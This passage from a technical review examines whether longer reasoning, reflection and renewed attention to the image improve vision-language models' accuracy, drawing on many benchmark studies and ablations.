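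Even where longer reasoning goes with more mistakes, the relation can be weak. *MM-THEBench* (2026) measures how often the steps in a multimodal model's reasoning contain hallucinations, which are statements the evidence doesn't support. Longer chains had slightly more hallucinations in their reasoning steps, but the correlations were below 0.25 in every model, so length accounted for at most about 6% of the variation. Mistakes about what the image shows mostly had no significant relation to length. The paper concludes that overthinking begins after perception. If so, extra length may have little effect on how accurately the model perceives the image.

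The same problem arises in studies of text models. *ThinknCheck* (2026), a study of a 1-billion-parameter model that checks factual claims, also reports that accuracy was highest at intermediate lengths. It states that length isn't the cause, because longer chains go with harder items. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) finds that wrong answers are significantly longer than right ones and raises the possibility that length itself introduces errors, making a question look harder than it is.

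### Comparing answers to the same question

Comparing many answers to the same question removes the effect of difficulty. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, did this with ten text models on 300 competition mathematics problems and 198 science questions. They sampled 16 answers per question and subtracted the question's average from each measurement. For example, if answers to a question average 3,000 characters, one of 2,000 characters counts as −1,000. They left out questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, since these can't show what separates right answers from wrong ones.

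The study measured reflection as the share of an answer's text that reviews earlier material instead of moving the solution forward. Another language model labelled the passages, and its labels matched human labels 90% of the time. Measuring a share avoids a problem with counting words from a list of reflective terms, which is that longer answers tend to score higher simply because they contain more words.

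For most models, shorter answers to the same question were right more often, and so were answers with a smaller share of review. This pattern was most consistent on the harder mathematics problems. But Claude 3.7 was right more often on mathematics when it reviewed more, and some of the DeepSeek models did better on easier problems with longer answers or more review. Because these comparisons are between answers to the same question, difficulty can't be the whole reason long, reflective answers are often wrong, at least in text models.

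*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) also adjusts length within each question and finds that it matters mainly on questions a model gets right only some of the time. On these questions, accuracy was highest for answers near or slightly below the average length of the correct answers, and lower for much shorter or much longer ones. Accuracy stayed high at nearly all lengths on easy questions and stayed low on the hardest.

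Part of that peak may come from the method, which measures every answer against the average length of the correct ones. If only two answers to a question are correct, both must lie within one standard deviation of their average, while wrong answers can lie anywhere. Correct answers would then cluster near that average even if length had no effect on accuracy. The bias should be small when a question has many correct answers.

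For reflection, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro built the comparison with other answers to the same problem into their definition of an aha moment. It has three conditions:

1. At every earlier checkpoint in training, the model mostly failed the problem.
2. At those checkpoints, it rarely changed its approach partway through an answer.
3. At the current checkpoint, answers with such a change are right more often than the model's answers to that problem overall, by more than a set margin.

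This standard is much stricter than finding the word "wait", because the behaviour must be new and must coincide with success on a problem the model could not previously solve. The study applied it to more than a million answers that Qwen2.5 and Llama models gave during GRPO training, on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. The models changed approach in about 6.3% of answers, and those answers were usually less accurate than the rest. Changes of approach did not become more frequent with training, and cases that met all three conditions were extremely rare.

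The result seriously challenges the idea that aha moments drive improvement, but the training runs were modest. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, and the biggest gain in accuracy was about 8 points, on mathematics. A model that learns little during training has few chances to solve new problems. DeepSeek's run on a far larger model may have been different, and none of these models worked with images.

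Comparing answers to the same question still leaves an important confounder, because an early mistake can make an answer both longer and wrong. Suppose a VLM correctly reads an angle as 40° in one answer and finishes in five lines. In another answer, it reads 50°, gets angles that don't add up, rechecks its arithmetic twice and still ends up wrong. The misreading caused the extra length and the reflection as well as the wrong answer.

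This seems to be common in text models, since many long answers in *Re²* stemmed from early mistakes. Feng and colleagues mapped each answer as a network of steps and measured the share that belonged to abandoned attempts. In all ten models, including Claude 3.7, answers with a higher share were more often wrong, in both mathematics and science. This share also predicted correctness more consistently than length or the amount of review did. Long and reflective answers may therefore often be wrong because they contain more failed attempts. To find out whether the reflection itself helps or harms, researchers have to keep the earlier steps or the solution plan fixed and change only what the model writes next.

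## What happens when length or reflection is changed on purpose?

Researchers have added reflection to models' answers, penalized it, removed written reasoning, and limited the number of tokens a model can use for reasoning. These experiments come closer to showing cause and effect than comparisons of answers written without intervention, but most change more than one thing at a time. Several of the best-controlled experiments used only text models.

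### Making a model reconsider

In *VL-Rethinker*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained instruct versions of Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO. Scores improved, but the models did not consistently correct themselves or write "wait" on their own, so the team forced them to reflect.

Training had two stages. The first used GRPO with Selective Sample Replay, which replaces questions that give no learning signal with earlier answers that had large advantages. In the second stage, after the model finished some of its answers, the training program appended a sentence prompting it to verify, correct or question what it had written, and the model continued from there. The program kept only the continuations that ended in the correct result and trained the model to reproduce them through SFT, alongside the reinforcement learning. The prompt also included an instruction to reflect regularly.

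The table gives the results for the 7B model. MMMU-Pro is a harder version of MMMU, and EMMA tests reasoning that depends on both text and images.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Plain GRPO | GRPO with replay | Replay and forced rethinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVision | 25.1 | 26.0 | 29.8 | 32.3 |
| MathVista | 68.2 | 70.9 | 72.4 | 74.9 |
| MathVerse | 46.3 | 51.4 | 53.2 | 54.2 |
| MMMU-Pro | 36.9 | 38.8 | 40.9 | 41.7 |
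| EMMA | 21.5 | 26.2 | 29.5 | 29.7 |

Forced rethinking added 1.4 points on average, about a fifth of the total 7-point gain. Replay, which does not involve reflection, added 2.5 points over plain GRPO.

Even the 1.4 points may not all come from reflection, because the second stage also gave the model a new prompt and extra SFT on correct answers. A fairer comparison would add the same amount of SFT on correct answers that contain no rethinking.

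Wang and colleagues also ran a cleaner test, in which they took the model trained without forced rethinking and made it reconsider every answer at test time. The weights stayed the same, so only the added prompt and the text generated after it could change the score. Accuracy rose on every benchmark, but on MathVision the relative gain was only 2.49%, from 29.8 to about 30.5. Reconsidering corrected some wrong answers but also made some right answers wrong.

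This is direct evidence that reflection can make a VLM more accurate, but the effect was small in this model. The effect could have been larger if the model had reconsidered only its wrong answers, though that would require a way to identify them first. The test also can't separate the effect of reflection from the effect of having a second try.

### Teaching reflection by example

*Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* tests whether fine-tuning on reflective answers before reinforcement learning helps a model. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on several kinds of solution, then trained each version with GRPO. Some solutions were plain worked answers from a larger model. One reflective kind joined a wrong solution to a right one with a stock passage beginning "Wait, perhaps we could consider it from a different perspective." For another, the larger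 model wrote a draft, criticized it and revised it.

The scores are averages over MathVision, MathVerse, MathVista and We-Math, another benchmark of visual mathematics:

| Cold-start examples | After SFT | After SFT and GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.00 | 48.79 |
| Worked solutions from a 32B model | 49.46 | 50.84 |
| Worked solutions from a 7B model | 47.45 | 50.01 |
| Wrong solution, stock reflection, right solution | 47.39 | 48.72 |
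| Draft, critique and revision | 45.87 | 49.54 |
| Incorrect solutions only | 45.22 | 48.26 |

Both reflective sets came from the 7B model, so the right comparison is with that model's plain solutions. After SFT, models trained on the plain and stitched solutions were level. After GRPO, the model that started from stitched solutions scored 1.3 points lower than the one that started from plain solutions, and no better than a model with no cold start.

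The stitched examples represent reflection poorly, though. The stock passage doesn't identify any mistake, and if training covered the whole text, as it normally does, the model also learned to write the wrong solution that comes before the passage.

A second experiment used more natural reflection. The researchers trained one model on 10,000 correct answers in which the 32B model had reflected unprompted, and another on 10,000 of the 32B model's correct answers chosen at random. The model trained on the reflective answers did worse. This is better evidence that reflective examples have no special value, but the two sets contain different questions, because the 32B model reflects on some questions more than others.

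The most surprising result, in the last row of the table, is that training only on incorrect solutions raised the average by 5.2 points, more than half the gain from correct ones. The paper concludes that a model can learn the structure of written reasoning even when the answers are wrong. But an incorrect solution may still contain mostly correct steps, so those steps could matter too. Incorrect solutions helped almost as much as correct ones on MathVision (4.9 points against 5.7), but much less on MathVerse (4.2 against 10.8), which tests whether a model reads the diagram. After GRPO, the model trained on incorrect solutions scored slightly lower than the one with no cold start.

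### Penalizing reflection

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, ran the opposite experiment on two text models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Both had learned to write long, reflective answers from DeepSeek-R1's output. The reward for an answer was

$$r = C\,(1 - \alpha_1 f_R - \alpha_2 f_L)$$

where $C$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The term $f_R$ grows with the number of words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", and $f_L$ grows with length, both measured against the model's correct answers. The weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ vary with how much the answer reflects, which Yu and colleagues use as a sign of difficulty.

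The smaller model's answers became 53.1% shorter, and its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose by 5.8 points. The larger model's answers became 35.0% shorter, and its accuracy rose by 2.7 points. Some of these gains probably come from the extra training on mathematics, since the comparison is with the original models. A model could also learn to avoid the penalized words but keep checking its work using different ones. Still, much of the original text was clearly unnecessary for these scores.

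When the smaller model skipped all of its reasoning, its answers became 81% shorter and its accuracy fell by 12.8 points.

### Direct answers against written reasoning

In VLMs, the effect of removing the reasoning depends on the task. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, asked 14 VLMs that had no special training in long reasoning to answer questions in two ways, either directly or after writing out their reasoning. They covered 12 kinds of task and reported average effects for these six:

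| Task | Change in score with written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | +6.1 |
| Questions about several images | +4.9 |
| Science | +2.9 |
| Questions that need outside knowledge about an image | −3.3 |
| Visual grounding (locating a described object) | −4.6 |
| Counting objects | −4.8 |

When given several images, the models tended to describe each one and then reason from the descriptions. Mathematics and science questions also require a lot of reasoning in text after the model has read the figure. An object's position is harder to put into words, and if the model writes down a wrong guess about it, the guess can cause errors in the rest of the answer.

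On logical and algorithmic puzzles, reasoning tended to help larger models but often made smaller ones do worse. Jin and colleagues found that more than 80% of the errors on logical tasks came from faulty reasoning about what the image showed, which more careful text alone may not fix.

Jin and colleagues also compared five open reasoning models with the models they were trained from. Average gains across the tasks were small, and they suspect that the training focused too much on mathematics. Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking, a commercial model from Google, improved much more, by 24.7 points on algorithmic tasks. These comparisons are less controlled than changing the prompt, because the reasoning versions had different training as well as longer answers.

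Shortening the reasoning gives a similar split. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that lowering the limit from 1,024 to 300 tokens generally reduced scores on reasoning benchmarks, but not on tests of perception and hallucination. The loss shows that the models were using their reasoning, but not that it had to be so long, because cutting it short can remove the last steps and the conclusion.

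Direct answers can also be right where reasoned ones are wrong. *Think or Not?* (2025) tests a 3B VLM on AITZ, a set of tasks about operating a phone. The model got 52.1% of them right both with and without reasoning, and another 14.5% right only without reasoning. Some of that 14.5% may be luck, since a model can give different answers on two tries at the same task.

### Reinforcement learning without reasoning

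A prompt that forbids reasoning may put a model at a disadvantage if its training has taught it to reason first. Li, Zhong and colleagues avoided this in *To Think or Not to Think* (2025, not the 2026 study with nearly the same title) by training Qwen2-VL's 2B and 7B instruct models with GRPO in three ways. One version wrote its reasoning before the answer, as usual. Another gave only the answer and earned its reward only if the whole output matched the stored solution exactly. The third gave its answer before its reasoning, so the reasoning could not affect the answer.

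| Model and test | Reasoning, then answer | Answer, then reasoning | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, CV-Bench | 70.36 | 73.65 | 76.76 |
| 2B, PuzzleVQA | 52.50 | 64.70 | 70.85 |
| 2B, MathVista | 44.90 | 48.50 | 48.80 |
| 2B, MathVision | 16.45 | 14.80 | 13.49 |
| 7B, CV-Bench | 80.36 | 81.61 | 80.67 |
| 7B, PuzzleVQA | 66.60 | 80.45 | 80.65 |
| 7B, MathVista | 64.60 | 62.00 | 59.10 |
| 7B, MathVision | 21.71 | 21.71 | 18.09 |

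PuzzleVQA contains puzzles about visual patterns, and the models had trained on similar ones. Li, Zhong and colleagues expected reasoning to help, but answering directly scored 14 points higher with the 7B model and 18 points higher with the 2B model. They suggest that the puzzles need visual reasoning and that putting it into words introduces errors, or that the models are not good enough at such puzzles.

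Li and colleagues used the same training source as VisualThinker, SAT, so their CV-Bench results are directly relevant to it. Their 2B model scored 76.76% without writing any reasoning. VisualThinker scored 59.47% in the original report and 70.58% with a cold start. The starting models and training schedules differ, so this doesn't show that reasoning lowered VisualThinker's score. But it is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' experiments, in which instruct models also did well on CV-Bench with short answers. Training without reasoning also took less time, 139 minutes instead of 599.

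In image classification, answer length fell sharply at certain steps of ordinary GRPO training while the accuracy reward jumped. This is the reverse of the pattern in DeepSeek's report. The model seems to have learned to write shorter answers because they received higher rewards.

Reasoning did help the 7B model with mathematics. On MathVista, it helped most with word problems, where the model scored 68.28% with reasoning and 56.45% without. Such problems often need several calculations, which are hard to complete before writing the first token of the answer.

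The answer-first results complicate this explanation. When the 7B model wrote its reasoning after the answer, it kept about half of its advantage on MathVista and all of it on MathVision. Text that comes after an answer can't have helped produce it, so some of the benefit must come from training. Perhaps learning to write explanations also improves direct answers. The answer-only version also had a stricter reward, which may have slowed its learning. The MathVision scores are consistent with a test of 304 questions, in which case the 3.6-point gap would be only 11 questions.

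Li and colleagues also found responses in which the final answer differed from the result of the reasoning. In these cases the final answer was right much more often, so the model evidently didn't derive every final answer from the text before it.

By contrast, removing the reasoning from a model trained to write it can sharply lower its accuracy. In *On the Suitability of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning to Visual Tasks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), who are not the R1-V team, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to identify 100 types of aircraft. After reinforcement learning with reasoning, it scored 83.32%, but only 63.57% when it had to answer directly. Before training, reasoning had lowered its score from 55.48% to 47.55%. The 20-point drop after training probably occurred because the model had learned the task in a format with reasoning, not because identifying aircraft had come to require that much reasoning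 in 300 training steps. Tests that only switch off a trained model's reasoning can therefore exaggerate how much the task needs it.

Other researchers have since adopted training without reasoning for visual recognition, including *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (2026). But a model can pick up some features of reasoning even when its reasoning mode is switched off during training. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports this in three text models. In 94% of comparisons, a judge rated the 8B model's answers after such training as more like reasoning than its earlier ones. The model's internal activations had also moved 56% of the way towards those of its reasoning mode. Li and colleagues' exact-match reward rules out reasoning in the text of a rewarded answer, but it doesn't rule out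 a similar internal change.

### Training towards a particular length

Zhou and colleagues' bonus for every extra token had produced repetition. Chen and colleagues tried to avoid this by limiting the bonus:

$$R = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(L-100)}}$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens. An answer of 95 tokens earns 0.007, one of 100 earns 0.5 and one of 105 earns 0.993. The bonus is therefore close to an on-off switch at 100 tokens. Once every answer to a question is comfortably past that point, they all earn the same bonus and it has no more effect on training.

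With this reward, answers got longer and accuracy on aircraft fell. On SAT's spatial questions, longer answers came with higher scores. Chen and colleagues conclude that more thinking helps on complicated tasks and hurts on simple ones, but they also write that encouraging more thinking brought no significant improvement overall. Their results are curves that appear to come from single runs, so small differences could be due to chance.

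The most systematic study of length is on text models. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters many times, changing only the length penalty between runs of the same model. In many cases accuracy rose with average length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with answers of about 6,600 tokens, but 19.5% without a length penalty, when it wrote more than 12,000 tokens. The pattern was weaker in Qwen3-1.7B, where the version without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best penalized one.

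Nohara and colleagues also sampled many answers to each problem and checked whether the most common one was correct. This measure kept improving with length even where average accuracy had stopped rising. An invented example with two problems shows how both can be true:

| Model | Right answers to problem A | Right answers to problem B | Average accuracy | Most common answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
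| Shorter reasoning | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 55% | A only |
| Longer reasoning | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10, with the wrong answers all different | 50% | A and B |

The model with longer reasoning is less likely to be right on any one try, but on both problems it now gives the right answer more often than any single wrong answer. Longer reasoning could therefore be worth the extra computation for someone who samples many answers and picks the most common one, even when it makes each answer less accurate. Nobody has yet shown that the same holds for VLMs.

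For VLMs, the nearest comparison concerns training data. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, describes models trained on concise, correct answers. The company's 4B model wrote about 30 tokens per answer and averaged 69.1% on 20 benchmarks, while Qwen3.5-4B wrote 1,284 tokens per answer and averaged 70.4%. DatologyAI estimates that Qwen3.5-4B used 35 times as much computation per correct answer.

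These two models differ in every aspect of their training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of length. DatologyAI also trained the same model on the original, uncurated data. The curated 4B version was 14.2 points more accurate and used less than half the computation per correct answer, but its data was better as well as shorter. When the company adjusted for answer length, curation's advantage remained. This suggests that better data caused most of the gain and that shorter answers did little harm.

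The company sells data curation, so it has an interest in this result, but it also reports where the reasoning models did better. It sorted the benchmarks into eight groups by ability. The reasoning model was better in four groups at 2B parameters and in one at 4B. The concise and reasoning models also got different questions right, so the short answers aren't just compressed versions of the long ones.

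### The case for more thinking

Many current models let the user set a thinking budget, a limit on the number of tokens the model can use for reasoning before it answers. Varying the budget doesn't change the weights, so it is a more direct test of whether longer reasoning helps than comparing two trained models.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *S1Arena-MM*, let 13 open models write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning about questions with fixed answer options. To test smaller budgets, they cut the same reasoning off earlier and read the probability the model gave each option. This method is especially careful because the beginning of the reasoning is identical at every budget.

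They compared these models with "immediate" models, which are trained to choose an option without writing anything first. On images, the best immediate model scored 4.9 points higher than the best general model with thinking off. With about 400 tokens of reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B overtook d3, an immediate model built from it. If d3 is the best immediate model on images, as the comparison implies, those 400 tokens raised Qwen3.8-27B's score by at least 4.9 points. On video, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B needed about 1,200 tokens to overtake d3. This is good evidence that reasoning makes current open VLMs more accurate on a broad set of tasks.

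Training Qwen3.8-27B to decide immediately, which produced d3, raised its image score nearly as much as 400 tokens of reasoning did for the original model. The best reasoning models had a small lead, and their probabilities were often worse. Lin and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities, so lower is better. With two options, a wrong answer at 60% confidence scores 0.72 and one at 99% scores 1.96. Reasoning worsened most models' Brier scores, which would happen if it made them more certain of their wrong answers as well as their right ones.

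Larger token budgets help most on some very demanding tasks. *PerceptionComp* (2026) tests models on questions about videos that require tracking objects, times and relations through several conditions. Gemini-2.5-Flash improved each time its budget doubled, from 1,024 tokens to 8,192. The paper suggests that the extra tokens let the model retain intermediate findings and apply the conditions in order.

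*Do Thought Streams Matter?* (2026), like *PerceptionComp*, uses closed models, but it finds an earlier limit. It scores how well Gemini models understand video scenes. Scores rose steeply over the first few hundred tokens and then levelled off. Going from 366 tokens to 718 brought only a small gain, and a version that used 1,021 did slightly worse. Some of these comparisons also switch between the Flash and Lite models, so length isn't the only difference.

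The largest effect is in *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), which tests numerical problems about diagrams. It estimates how large an answer can be before a model gets only half of such problems right. Across 14 settings of nine models, using ten times as many tokens was associated with a limit about 1,700 times as large (3.24 powers of ten), though the uncertainty range is wide, from about 130 to 25,000 times. Large answers may require long calculations, where writing down intermediate results should help most.

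The study also set exact token limits for open models. Seven of eight tests with Gemma 4 showed the same tendency, as did both tests that gave Qwen3-VL the problem as text. Larger budgets helped partly by letting models finish more answers before the limit. That part of the benefit doesn't reflect better reasoning, because the models were completing calculations they had already begun.

### What the useful tokens contain

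A longer answer may take a different approach to the problem or use more words for the same approach. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, separated these two cases in 25 text models. They sampled many answers to each question and paired short ones with others at least 1.5 times as long. A language model checked that both answers in a pair followed the same plan, with the numbers in the answers hidden so that it couldn't just match the results.

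In Qwen3-4B's unpaired answers, length had a correlation of −0.252 with accuracy. The correlation almost disappeared when the answers being compared followed the same plan. For 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer answers were 0.5 percentage points less accurate on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. For a group of models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the longer answers were 1.9 points more accurate.

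Wang and Reid then examined what the longer answers added. In the models trained on R1's output, the extra text more often verified a result or substituted it back into the problem when the longer answer won than when it lost. Verification was also more common in the winning answers of the independently trained models. Restating or elaborating on a step did not distinguish pairs the longer answer won from pairs it lost.

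In a second experiment, a model completed the answer from short and long versions of the same reasoning with the numbers hidden. The long version usually helped by 1 to 4 points, depending on how well it was written. With every number hidden, filler of the same length without any reasoning didn't help, so extra computation alone can't explain the gain.

These results support reflection that checks something, but they leave out its most important use, which is finding a mistake and changing the plan. The comparison only includes pairs of longer and shorter answers that follow the same plan, so it excludes these cases. An average effect near zero shows that extra words on the same plan rarely matter, but changing the plan could still help.

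When thinking helps a VLM, the useful part is often an intermediate result that can be put into words. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tests this with pictures of small objects made of colored blocks. Twelve open models answered with thinking off and with a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens. The thinking runs also used a prompt that divided the task into steps, so the effects aren't due to length alone. Thinking with this prompt improved accuracy by 13.8 points on whether an object would fit in a container and by 13.9 points on how many different colors it had. For these tasks, the models could write down and compare dimensions or list the colors.

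Listing blocks while thinking helps a model little if it has misread them. When the models had to count the blocks of every color, thinking raised accuracy only from 0.7% to 1.0%, while humans got 93.3% right. On the total number of blocks, accuracy fell with thinking and fell further with larger thinking budgets.

The visual input to Qwen3.5-27B's language model sometimes contained information that the VLM failed to report. A small, separately trained network recovered the exact color counts from that input for 65.0% of objects, while the VLM reported them correctly for 3.0%. After fine-tuning on the counting task, the VLM got 68.6% right. But when shown the images and asked which colors were most common, the fine-tuned VLM was right only 35.0% of the time. It was right 74.2% of the time when given its own counts as text, and 99.4% of the time when those counts were correct.

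## When a model says it is checking the image, is it?

In the tests with colored blocks, the visual input to Qwen3.5-27B's language model often contained color counts that the model failed to report. A model can have visual information without using it, so the phrase "let me look at the image again" is weak evidence that it is relying on the image. To check, researchers have measured how much the image influences each token, and some have also trained models to rely more on the image.

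### What looking again can mean

In a model that encodes the image only once, looking again means drawing more on the visual tokens already in the context. The model can do this while generating any token, whether or not the text mentions the image. It can also generate text about checking the image without using the visual tokens more than usual.

Returning to the same visual tokens can still be useful. Suppose a VLM has written down one angle of a triangle and later gets stuck. The visual tokens may also contain the length of a side, which the model can retrieve. But the model can't recover detail that the encoder lost, such as a label too small to read.

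If a model looks at the image again when it says it is checking, the image should influence the tokens after that phrase more than it would have without the phrase.

### Measuring reliance on the image

The simplest measure is the average attention weight from each new token to the visual tokens. *Look Again, Think Slowly* (Jian, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in VLMs trained for reasoning, this average fell to 20–30% of its starting level about 300 tokens into an answer to an MMMU question.

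Some of that fall is automatic, because the attention weights over the context add up to 1. Suppose there are 400 visual tokens and 100 question tokens, and the model weighs every token equally. The image gets 80% of the attention at the start of the answer, 50% after 300 tokens and 27% after 1,000. Its share at 300 tokens is 62.5% of the starting level, so the measured fall is steeper than dilution alone would produce. The amount of dilution depends on the size of the image and the question.

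Attention also shows only where a model draws information from. It doesn't show whether that information changes the output. For this, Jian and colleagues let the model write part of an answer, removed the visual tokens and checked how far its predictions for the next token changed. They measured the change with the Hellinger distance:

$$H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

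Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities of token $i$ with and without the image. The distance is 0 if the predictions are identical and 1 if they have no tokens in common. For example, if the model gives "40" a probability of 80% and "50" a probability of 20% with the image, but gives each 50% without it, the distance is about 0.23.

This distance also fell sharply as answers got longer. OpenVLThinker-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-VL further trained with SFT and reinforcement learning, scored lower than the original model on both measures.

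This measure can fall without the model neglecting the image. Once a model has correctly written "the angle is 40°", it can finish the calculation from its own text, and removing the image will change little. The distance can also be large when a model depends heavily on an image that it misreads. Removing the image also puts the model in an unusual situation, which could itself disturb the predictions.

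Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection Anchors for Propagation-Aware Visual Retention in Long-Chain Multimodal Reasoning*, measured both attention to the image and the effect of masking it in 500 answers from Qwen3-VL-2B, of which 178 were right. Attention followed much the same course in right and wrong answers, but the effect of masking fell towards zero faster in wrong ones. Masking therefore seems more informative, although the right and wrong answers were to different questions, and some questions may require more use of the image.

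Attention is somewhat informative, however. Gong and colleagues also hid 20% of the image patches on 100 questions. Hiding the patches that got the most attention at certain early points in the reasoning lowered a GRPO-trained model's accuracy by 24.3 points, compared with 19.7 points for hiding the same number at random.

### Visual reflection fades during an answer

Jin and colleagues split each model's answers into ten parts with equal numbers of tokens and had GPT-4.1 label the reflection in each part. "Maybe I misinterpreted the object in the picture" counted as visual reflection, while "my earlier assumption might be wrong" counted as verbal reflection, which concerns the argument.

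Reasoning models such as QVQ-72B-Preview produced more verbal and visual reflection than ordinary models such as Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Verbal reflection became more common up to the middle of the answer and then declined, while visual reflection declined steadily from the start. Jin and colleagues call this pattern "Look Light, Think Heavy".

Part of the decline is probably sensible, because a model needs to read a diagram before it can calculate anything from it. But an early misreading may not become apparent until much later, when the numbers don't fit. A second look at the image would be most useful then, but these models' outputs rarely mention one that late.

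The models' mistakes also suggest that a second look at the image would be worthwhile. The researchers used OpenAI's o4-mini to turn intermediate steps of the problems into separate questions. Some required the image, such as whether two shapes were similar, and others required only text, such as solving an equation. Models scored about 20 points lower on the visual questions. Across models, visual scores correlated more strongly than text-only scores with success on the full problems.

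In another test, Jin and colleagues covered essential parts of MathVista images with mosaics. Both kinds of reflection became more common, so the models' expressions of doubt depend on what is in the image and aren't just stock phrases. But the models seldom declined to answer, even when the information they needed was missing.

The researchers conclude that the visual reflection is shallow. Training may also be part of the reason, because a reward for correct final answers gives nothing for "I can't tell" but sometimes rewards a guess. A model trained this way could detect that something is missing and still guess.

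### Longer reasoning and hallucination

If the image loses influence as an answer grows, longer reasoning should produce more mistakes about what the image shows. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they came from, on five benchmarks that focus on perception and hallucination. The reasoning models did worse overall at both 3 and 7 billion parameters. On four of the benchmarks, the original models scored highest, models trained with reinforcement learning alone came next, and models trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning scored lowest.

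These comparisons involve different training as well as different lengths. The researchers' own benchmark, RH-Bench, has 500 perception questions and 500 reasoning questions, and its results for 7B models show the difficulty:

| Model | Training | Average length on perception questions | Perception accuracy | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean-R1 | RL | 90.4 | 62.3 | 51.8 |
| ThinkLite-VL | RL | 110.4 | 63.3 | 50.4 |
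| MM-Eureka | RL | 139.6 | 62.0 | 54.0 |
| MM-R1 | RL | 139.6 | 60.3 | 54.0 |
| R1-OneVision | SFT, then RL | 162.9 | 55.7 | 44.2 |
| OpenVLThinker | SFT, then RL | 187.7 | 59.2 | 48.9 |

The two models with the longest answers had the lowest perception accuracy, but they are also the only two that had SFT first, so either the length or the SFT could explain their scores. "Hallucination" here also covers any wrong option on a multiple-choice perception question, whatever caused the mistake.

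Liu and colleagues therefore varied the length of reasoning within the same model. They limited the number of tokens, added "Wait" to make the model continue, or steered its internal activations. To steer them, they calculated the average difference between activations in long and short answers, then added or subtracted a small multiple of it while the model was writing.

With all three methods, accuracy generally rose with length and then fell. The best length was longer for MathVista than for the hallucination benchmark MMHal, where short or moderate lengths worked best. The steering tests covered reasoning of up to 300 tokens on perception tasks and up to 600 on reasoning tasks, far fewer than the thousands that some current models write.

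This is better evidence than the comparison between models, because the weights and the questions stay the same. But besides changing the length, the steering could also make the model behave as if a question were harder, because the long and short answers came from different questions and long answers tend to come from hard ones.

When Liu and colleagues kept the reasoning format but left it empty, accuracy fell on perception tasks as well as reasoning tasks. This doesn't support the simple reading of the title, that a model sees better when it thinks less. As with the aircraft model that had to answer directly, some of that loss may come from forcing a model out of the format it learned in training.

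The researchers propose that the extra hallucinations are caused by falling attention to the image. In one example, a model correctly recognized a gray wall after normal reasoning. When they steered it to reason for longer, it paid less attention to the image and got the answer wrong. But the steering changed activations throughout the language model, so the lower attention could be a side effect of whatever caused the mistake.

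### Can a model recognize its own right answers?

Looking again is only useful if the model can recognize a mistake when it sees one. Wu and colleagues tested this self-verification in the five VLMs whose reflective answers they had also examined. Each model wrote four or eight answers to a question and then chose the best one, either with or without the image. The researchers compared these choices with majority voting, which requires no judgement from the model. The table gives accuracy with four answers per question:

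| Model | GeoQA: chosen with image | GeoQA: chosen without image | GeoQA: majority vote | MathVista: chosen with image | MathVista: chosen without image | MathVista: majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-VL-2B | 28.9 | 28.2 | 30.2 | 39.2 | 40.9 | 52.7 |
| R1-VL-7B | 44.6 | 43.9 | 44.2 | 59.3 | 63.8 | 65.2 |
| VLAA-Thinker-3B | 27.5 | 31.6 | 46.4 | 50.3 | 52.1 | 66.2 |
| VLAA-Thinker-7B | 44.3 | 46.2 | 52.1 | 65.5 | 58.2 | 71.6 |
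| VL-Rethinker-7B | 59.9 | 59.8 | 61.9 | 75.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 |

Including the tests with eight answers, majority voting beat the model's own choice with the image in 19 of 20 comparisons, by an average of 7.6 points. VLAA-Thinker-3B accounts for half of the total gap. On GeoQA, its own choices were right 27.5% of the time, compared with 44.2% when it wrote a single answer by greedy decoding. Wu and colleagues explain that the VLAA models tended to solve the question again instead of choosing an answer, so their low scores partly reflect a failure to follow the instructions.

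The paper also states that the models verify better without the image, but its results don't support this as a general claim. Removing the image improved accuracy in 10 of the 20 comparisons, reduced it in nine and made no difference in one, with an average gain of about 0.1 points. Some effects were large, though. On MathVista with four answers, removing the image lowered VLAA-Thinker-7B's accuracy by 7.3 points and raised R1-VL-7B's by 4.5.

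Since the image made almost no difference on average, these models generally seem to have made poor use of it when judging their answers. One reason may be that the answers already describe the image, so a model can compare the descriptions without checking which is right.

The test provides less evidence about careful checking. The prompt required the model to begin with "I choose response" and a number, then give a reason, so the explanation couldn't affect the choice. The test therefore measures a quick judgement, and the same models might do better if they could compare the answers with the image before choosing.

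### Training a model to look again

Jian and colleagues argue that earlier models reflect mainly on text because their training examples came from language models reasoning about written descriptions of images. A language model that has only a caption can't go back to the picture, so its examples can't teach a VLM to do so.

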